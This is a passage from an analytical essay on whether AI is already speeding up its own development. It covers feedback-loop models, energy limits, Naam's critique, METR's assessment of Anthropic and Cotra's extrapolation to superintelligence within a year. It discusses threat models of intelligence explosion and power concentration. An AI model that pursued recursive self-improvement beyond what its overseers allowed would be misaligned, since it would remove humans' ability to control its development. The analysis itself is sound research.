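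The forecast can't be used to judge whether an explosion will happen, because its assumptions exclude one. In the main model, neither human nor AI labour contributes to algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, but they didn't add AI researchers, whose numbers could grow far faster. The estimate of ε also relies on only two model families, and there were signs that ε falls as models get larger, which would lengthen the delays. However, horizons have recently doubled in well under seven months, the doubling time for 2019–2025, so AI may pass some of the milestones before compute growth slows.

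The compute in the model's equation includes experiments, and Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 ran at nearly three times its 2025 rate. Whitfill and colleagues would expect that spending to produce better algorithms, so Anthropic's success in 2026 with fairly small training runs need not count against the model.

### Three loops with different delays

AI could eventually speed up the build-out as well as benefit from it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, it improves chip technology. In the third, AI and robots produce more chips by building and running factories, power stations and everything else in the supply chain.

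The software loop alone would drive a software explosion. The software and chip technology loops together would drive what Davidson and his co-authors call an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops would drive a full-stack explosion.

| Loop | What a cycle involves | Rough time at present |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Find a better algorithm, train a model with it | Weeks to months |
| Chip technology | Design a chip, manufacture it, install it | One to several years |
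| Chip production | Build and equip a factory, and its power supply | Several years |

The slower loops have more room to grow. Davidson and his co-authors think effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that chips and factories could keep an explosion going after software could no longer be improved. Davidson's estimates of r for hardware, 5 to 7, also suggest that research has historically had higher returns in hardware than in software. But a hardware explosion would start slowly. If the first cycle takes three years and each later cycle is a fifth shorter than the one before, the fifth cycle takes about 15 months and finishes more than ten years after the start.

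A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs nothing from outside a data centre. A full-stack explosion would involve many countries, since no country makes all the machines and materials that advanced chips require. Rivals would have years to notice it, and some could refuse to supply parts it needs.

More chips don't by themselves create a feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

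R = χa/σ

In Burtsev's basic model, a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity by an amount a. The fraction χ survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ measures how much harder the next gain is to find. Together these determine R, and when R is above 1, gains amplify from one cycle to the next. Extra compute makes research faster in this model but leaves R unchanged, so a company with new chips can progress very quickly even if R is below 1. Conversely, a chip shortage can limit how much AI anyone can use even if R is above 1.

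Burtsev also shows that several organisations can cross the threshold together when none could alone. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the pair has an R of 1.1. Something similar could be true of a company that writes AI software and another that uses it to design chips.

### How far away the physical limits are

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961:

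E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, 120 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But a single multiplication erases many bits, which makes the gap smaller. If it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 120,000 times the minimum.

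Today's kind of silicon chip will stop improving well before that. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the energy used to switch transistors, the energy used to send signals along wires and the energy lost to leakage. Their central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then.

The table combines these limits with a limit on electricity. The world generates about 3,500 GW on average, about 350 times what the AI chips sold by about the end of 2025 would draw. Each row unrealistically assumes that AI gets all of this electricity.

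| Chips | Compute compared with the end of 2025 | Years to get there at threefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| As efficient as an H100 | 350 times | 5 |
| At the estimated limit of silicon | 70,000 times | 10 |
| At the Landauer limit, 1,000 bits per operation | 40 million times | 16 |

The limits are orders of magnitude apart, but exponential growth would get from one to the next in a few years. Today's threefold growth therefore can't last far into the 2030s without either new sources of energy or something better than silicon. Memory, grid connections and money are more likely to slow it before then. The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which could in principle avoid most erasure, might get around it, but nobody has built a practical one.

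Some sceptics think energy rules out a singularity. In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke assumes that the Landauer limit holds and reversible computing is impractical, and takes this to imply an energy cost of about one euro per 10²² operations. Hippke also assumes that intelligence rises more slowly than compute, because work never divides perfectly among processors and algorithms will eventually stop improving. On these assumptions, a few extra points of intelligence might require ten times the power, and growth would break down before reaching a singularity.

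If "singularity" is meant strictly, as infinite growth, the conclusion is right but hardly needs the argument, since, as one reply to the post observes, nothing in a finite universe becomes infinite. In any looser sense, the price Hippke gives for computation is far too low to prevent a singularity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, one euro buys 18 million joules, so 10²² operations for a euro works out at 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each. That is about 200 times less energy than an H100 uses per operation, but still hundreds of thousands of times the Landauer minimum for one bit, so the figure is closer to a forecast of what silicon can do than to a physical limit.

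Computation is also very cheap. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, one euro would pay for about 2,800 hours of human-level thought. Even an H100 running at full speed would use only about 7 cents of electricity per hour of such thought. If the brain does a hundred times more operations, the H100 electricity would cost about 7 euros an hour, still less than a researcher's wage.

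Another reply is that the brain proves physics allows intelligence to run on little energy. A 20-year-old genius has used about 3 megawatt-hours for thinking since birth, which would cost no more than $30 according to the reply. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost $300, still trivial beside the cost of training a model. Hippke objects that evolution had already spent enormous amounts of energy designing the brain. That is a fair point about how hard an efficient design may be to find, but it doesn't show that such a design would need much energy once found.

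Hippke's assumption about diminishing returns is better supported than the one about energy. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, estimate that ten times the training compute makes the horizon only 2.8 times as long. With fixed algorithms, a thousandfold longer horizon would take about four million times the training compute, which is more than silicon chips at their estimated limit could provide with all the world's electricity. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from better algorithms.

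## Naam's case that the feedback loop is too weak

AI research can accelerate on its own only if each gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to make the next gain come faster. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argues that this speedup is several times too small. He uses the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu. METR announced the paper on its *Notes* page in July 2026, and a revised version followed in September.

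### One trip round the loop

In the model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and extra research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put a number on each of these links and multiply them:

loop strength = r × e × c

Here r is the returns to research, as in Eth and Davidson's model. The response of research effort, e, is the proportional increase in effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on Ho and colleagues' single scale of capability. The last number, c, is how many ECI points AI gains each time algorithmic efficiency rises 2.72-fold (one unit on a natural-log scale).

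Suppose a discovery makes algorithms 10% more efficient and the loop strength is 0.5. The extra research this allows eventually adds another 5%, then 2.5% and so on, for a total of about 20%. At a strength of 1 the later gains don't shrink, and above 1 they grow, so progress speeds up even if a company adds no staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite within a finite time, which is a singularity in the strict sense.

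| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year |
| c | 6.5 | Scores of models trained with different amounts of compute |
| e | Must exceed 0.15 | 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) |

Each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

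Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about e, so they make a rough estimate from the experience of Anthropic's engineers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, then

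e = ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

and the loop strength is about 0.56. To reach 1, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could pass the threshold in the near future.

### A shortfall of five to ten times

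Naam (2026) writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". A loop with a strength of 0.56 would need to be only 1.8 times as strong, so Naam's figure implies that AI adds far less to research than Anthropic's engineers reported.

The model's published values can produce a gap as large as Naam's in at least two ways. The reconstruction below is based on those values, and Naam's own working may differ.

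The loop is weaker if staff count as only part of research. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of spending on AI research, which leaves a third for people. If labour also accounts for a third of the effect, making every engineer four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)). The loop strength is then 0.19, and it would have to rise about fivefold for an intelligence explosion. If engineers become only twice as productive, it would have to rise nearly elevenfold. Twofold is a reasonable figure, though METR's Thomas Kwa argues, according to the *Notes* page, that individual researchers at Anthropic gain more than that from coding agents, because contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before.

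The other way is to look at how much companies spend on artificial researchers:

e = γ × S

S is the share of the research budget that pays for running AI models as researchers. A company that spends its money well gets the same benefit from the last dollar whether it goes on staff, experiments or AI, so if running AI takes 10% of the budget, running 1% more AI adds 0.1% to research effort. The factor γ converts an improvement in AI capability into the equivalent increase in copies of the old model. Cunningham and colleagues take it to be between 0.15 and 0.3, which makes one ECI point equivalent to roughly 15 to 30% more copies.

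| Share of research budget spent on running AI | Loop strength | How many times stronger the loop must get |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05–0.10 | 10–21 |
| 10% | 0.10–0.20 | 5–10 |
| 25% | 0.24–0.49 | 2–4 |
| 50% | 0.49–0.98 | 1.03–2 |
| 100% | 0.98–1.95 | at most 1.03 |

A share of 10% gives exactly Naam's range. But Cunningham and colleagues found no published figure for the share at any company, and the estimate of γ combines two older studies that used different tasks and generations of models. The method also assumes that companies have already found the right balance between people, experiments and AI. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it started at no more than 1%.

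OpenAI has published more about this than its rivals. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

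One of those measures is the 3.1 agent workdays that OpenAI's research organisation runs for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this counts the hours agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the total. The figure is therefore as consistent with Naam's weak feedback loop as with a strong one.

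According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam interprets OpenAI's data to mean that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, says he is agnostic about the conclusion.

### More effort for the same progress

Naam also argues that research gets harder as it advances, so each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Keeping the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

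In the model, when r is 1, algorithmic efficiency triples only when research effort triples. If effort came entirely from people, a company with 1,000 researchers would need 243,000 five years later to keep efficiency tripling every year. No company could hire that many, so AI would have to do most of the extra work. AI could therefore contribute far more each year without speeding up progress.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It found that research productivity had fallen in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so that steady growth took more and more research effort. Thorstad took his Moore's law example from their work for his philosophical case against the singularity hypothesis. He argues that decades of accelerating growth in intelligence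 would be so unusual that anyone predicting it needs very strong evidence. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had earlier described a "complexity brake", in which further progress gets harder as scientists understand intelligence better.

Naam's argument differs from Thorstad's mainly in quantifying the gap. This matters because falling research productivity doesn't by itself establish whether the feedback loop is too weak. Bloom and his co-authors studied industries whose products didn't do the research. Their finding implies that progress slows if research effort stays constant, but an AI system that improves also adds to that effort. Researchers would have to measure whether it adds enough to offset the fall in productivity, and they can't do that with data from the industries Bloom studied.

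AI may also run out of improvements in the areas where it helps most. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where researchers can check results easily, such as making existing code run faster. If that code already runs at half the highest possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. A company might then see a burst of progress that stops when the remaining work depends on things AI is worse at, such as designing new architectures.

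There is good evidence that AI progress is getting more expensive, but it is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it may seem. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress required more research spending, but also that progress had accelerated, whereas Naam sees no sign of acceleration. Capability scores have risen roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each further 4.5 points on the ECI takes another doubling of compute even when nothing is slowing down. Ord noticed the same problem with chess ratings. A rising price per point would count more strongly against an explosion if the points measured equal amounts of research ability, which nobody has shown.

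### Benchmarks and real research

Naam thinks benchmarks make AI look much better at research than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. His estimate from benchmark trends is a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

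Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches the benchmark estimates to the models the companies measured, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

The results depend heavily on the choice of 80% as the success threshold. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) cites figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. A system that completes nearly half of tasks lasting several hours, but whose success rate falls below 80% on tasks longer than about 12 minutes, must often fail for reasons other than length.

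Some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection that Naam lists among his critics' replies. If 15% are impossible, perhaps because someone left out a necessary file, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A few bad tasks could therefore make the measured horizon very short. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, which raises scores but makes the benchmarks less like a researcher's working day. OpenAI would need to report how experienced people do on the same tasks to show how much of the gap is due to the AI's limitations.

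Tests of whole research projects give some support to Naam's point. A group led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan set AI agents to do open-ended research and found weaknesses in creativity and judgement, among other areas. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other studies. Trehan and Chopra (2026) made four attempts at fully autonomous research and saw problems both in choosing what to try and in carrying it out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. These results are compatible, because an idea can look good to a reviewer and still fail when somebody tests it.

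Narayanan puts little weight on his own group's findings because developers may soon overcome the weaknesses it identified. He is more concerned that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Organisations can count papers, experiments and lines of code as they appear, but often recognise real progress only years later. If researchers at every company use similar models, their ideas may also become more alike. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks that is too hard to specify, and thinks this work will limit the pace of progress even when AI can do every defined task.

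### Replies to Naam

Some critics object that the ECI is the wrong measure. The choice of units doesn't affect the result. If every point became ten, each new point would raise research effort by a tenth as much, but better algorithms would add ten times as many points, so the loop strength would stay the same. The objection is stronger if the index misses some of the abilities that make a good researcher, because two models with nearly equal scores could then differ greatly in how much they speed up research.

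Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones, so an index built from many kinds of tests might miss the start of a research explosion.

The estimate of 9% per point is also an average over the whole period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, so it could hide a change within that period. Suppose the first eight points raised research effort by only 2% each, since early coding agents were of doubtful value. To reach the same fourfold total, the last eight must then have raised it by about 15% each, which is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Nobody has measured whether the gains came this late, but Cunningham and colleagues expect e to rise as models improve. They note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5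 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects a sudden change of this kind. According to Smith, Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a famous open problem in 88 hours in 2026. He argues that AI surpasses the best people within a few years in any field where developers can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, and that AI research is such a field. The comparison works well for small experiments with a clear score, but less well for ideas whose benefits appear only in a full-size training run. Such a run may take months and be very expensive, while a computer can check a formal proof quickly.

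Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. His comparison with OpenAI's data suggests that people can also correctly predict high benchmark scores and then overestimate how useful the models will be. The past record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI will never do a certain task, but it gives less guidance on the strength of the feedback loop, which forecasters had hardly tried to measure before 2026.

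### The number that matters most

A higher value of e, the response of research effort to better AI, would change Naam's result most. The other two inputs are also uncertain, but over a smaller range. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of algorithmic progress for the whole development process that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, compared with the threefold figure they used. At tenfold, r would be about 2.1 if research effort still tripled each year. That would raise a loop strength of 0.56 to 1.2, past the threshold, but it would only about halve a gap of five to ten times.

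By contrast, e could rise fivefold just because a company that had spent 10% of its research budget on running AI now thought it worth spending 50%. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI already use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, which would come to nearly $6 million each over 250 working days. But higher spending is evidence of a stronger loop only if the results are worth the money, and a company in a race might overspend. γ is just as important. The estimate of 0.15 to 0.3 treats a better model as a replacement for a modest number of extra copies, but Tadepalli doubted that any number of weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. If he is right, the estimate of γ is too low, and the gap Naam calculates is too large.

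In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised his view of this link more than any other after METR's November assessment of Anthropic. He now thinks each rise in capability brings much more research labour than he had assumed. He changed his estimate of how far extra labour can make up for scarce experimental compute only slightly, and he thinks the outcome "could still go either way". The assessment appeared after Naam's first essay, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

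AI progress doesn't stall even on Naam's figures. He expects it to be incredibly rapid compared with almost any other technology, and his essay argues only against a sudden jump to superintelligence in the near future. A loop that can't sustain itself still adds to the effect of new staff and chips. In the model, if those inputs keep growing at a steady rate, algorithms improve 1.25 times as fast with a loop strength of 0.2 as with no loop, and 2.3 times as fast with a strength of 0.56.

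The underlying growth is also fast. If algorithmic efficiency and training compute each triple in a year, AI gains about 14 ECI points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Progress would continue at that steady rate, without accelerating into an explosion, for as long as companies could pay for the chips and researchers.

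## METR's measurement of AI-driven research at Anthropic

Naam and Cunningham's team had to rely on surveys and budgets to estimate how much AI speeds up research at a leading company. METR has since spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development.

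METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the combined hours of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited them. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

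METR didn't try the unreleased models or ask to, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It did receive their test scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. The dates matter because a model can help with research long before its public release, or without ever being released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the scores of newer internal models don't fit the view that progress made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view.

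### The index and the estimates

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Such an index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Statisticians estimate these numbers together from a large table of scores, so they can compare two models that never took the same test.

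The formula also makes easy benchmarks less reliable for measuring strong models. A rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can shift a strong model's place on the scale. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of the company's benchmarks, and METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be wrong.

METR compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

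| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The true range of uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval, and its lower end includes hardly any acceleration.

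METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the later rise looks bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. A slow stretch at Anthropic before October 2025 could also exaggerate the change. Most, but not all, of METR's team accepted the overall judgement of about twofold.

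### How much of it comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2.

This figure is a subjective judgement. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which removed one rival explanation for the faster pace. It thought causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but that AI was the main reason the pace was still high a year later. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

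Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this evidence might not have resolved the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

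Ruling out training compute still leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

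Suppose AI lets researchers do four times as much work and the company quadruples their compute to match. Software progress also quadruples, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. Labour's share of the increase is 55% on a logarithmic scale, so AI's share is 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. This simplified version of the argument is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under 50%.

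The objection is serious, given how fast Anthropic's research spending has grown, but the dispute is partly about definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI helped cause that part of the acceleration too. However, a software-only explosion would have to happen without new chips, so Tadepalli's lower figure is more relevant to judging whether one is near.

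### A single speed-up or a compounding one

AECI scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a steady rise in scores already means that effective compute is growing exponentially. METR found that scores had begun to rise about twice as fast. In an intelligence explosion, AI's own contribution would have to keep increasing the rate.

The table compares a company whose pace of progress doubles once and stays there with one whose pace rises 11% every month. Both make as much progress in the first year as they would have made in two years at their earlier pace, so one year of data can't distinguish the two cases.

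| Months since the change | Pace doubles once | Pace rises 11% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 years' worth | 0.7 years' worth |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 4 | 9 |
| 36 | 6 | 34 |

During the first year, the two companies are never more than about four months' worth of earlier progress apart, which is well within METR's margin of error. A year later the gap is five years' worth. METR did think the newer internal models made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a one-time jump in capability, but both columns describe a lasting change, so this doesn't help distinguish them.

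A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can also permanently double the pace of progress. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with two-thirds of the necessary strength eventually makes algorithms improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and training compute kept growing as before, the overall pace would double. So Naam could accept METR's estimate and still argue that the loop falls short of the threshold, though he would have to give up the larger shortfalls he calculated.

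### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves.

She reasons that capability depends on both training compute and software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to supply all the extra progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour must rise by the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.

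Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She thinks that after several months, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She compares this to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched that speedup by hiring more people, however many.

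The squaring makes her result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The next table repeats her calculation for other values of that estimate. It assumes that software and training compute contributed equally to earlier progress, and it leaves out her last adjustment.

| Overall pace | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
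| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Every row is within the range that METR said would not surprise it. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure agrees well with the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff report from the best internal model. The staff figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR study, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

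Kwa (2026) reached a much lower number in July from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The answer barely changes whether or not coding and other research work can easily replace each other. Kwa's own best guess is a speed-up of about 2.5 times, since AI tends to write longer code and people use it for things that hardly matter. On the same assumptions, a tenfold speed-up would require a hundredfold rise in code, or a lot of help from AI with the rest of the job, which is thinking, planning and discussion. The amount of code rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to eight times by the second quarter of 2026, so AI may well have been speeding up researchers more by October than when Kwa wrote.

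Cotra's last step goes from the present speed-up to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. She expects better AI to speed up researchers further, which produces better AI sooner. *If* the acceleration compounds in this way, she writes, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

METR's findings on bottlenecks are compatible with her forecast but give it little support. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and no strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind these findings. But further acceleration could mean a rise from twice the old pace to three times, which would leave AI well short of superintelligence after a year. Ord's point about generation time also applies. If each new model takes three months, only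 four generations fit into the year, and each would have to be a very large step.

The assessment changed some minds, including Greenblatt's. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he had thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

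### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's. Its August risk report estimated the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report gave a central estimate just under twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this point imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. She may be right, but METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and if progress in that earlier period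 was unusually slow, the past year was less than twice as fast as Anthropic's best earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the fullest public description of how the company uses AI in research. It reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. METR's 80% is a different measure, a share of the acceleration. Claude could write nearly all the code and still account for little of the progress if writing code was never what slowed researchers down.

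The same account includes a more direct test of research ability. Each new model gets a program that trains a small AI system and has to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so readers should not expect real training runs to speed up this much.

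In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

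Anthropic also tested the models' judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

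The evidence is strong that AI can carry out experiments, but much weaker that it can decide which ones to run. METR's interviews also indicate that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned good judgement, because most progress comes from routine trial and error and each person can direct more and more of it. This seems too optimistic. If only people can choose research directions, choosing them becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Even if it is only 5% of the total work, it limits the speed-up to twentyfold. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to choose directions too.

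Anthropic has already met a smaller limit of this kind, when its staff couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company partly solved this with an automated reviewer, which in a retrospective test would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The bottleneck appeared and was partly fixed within a few months, which may be why METR found no obvious obstacle even though people at the company complain of several.

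Anthropic thinks progress could stall, either because chips and energy run short or because scaling up training can't produce good judgement, but it doesn't expect this. It thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results.

### Missing evidence and the meaning of "self"

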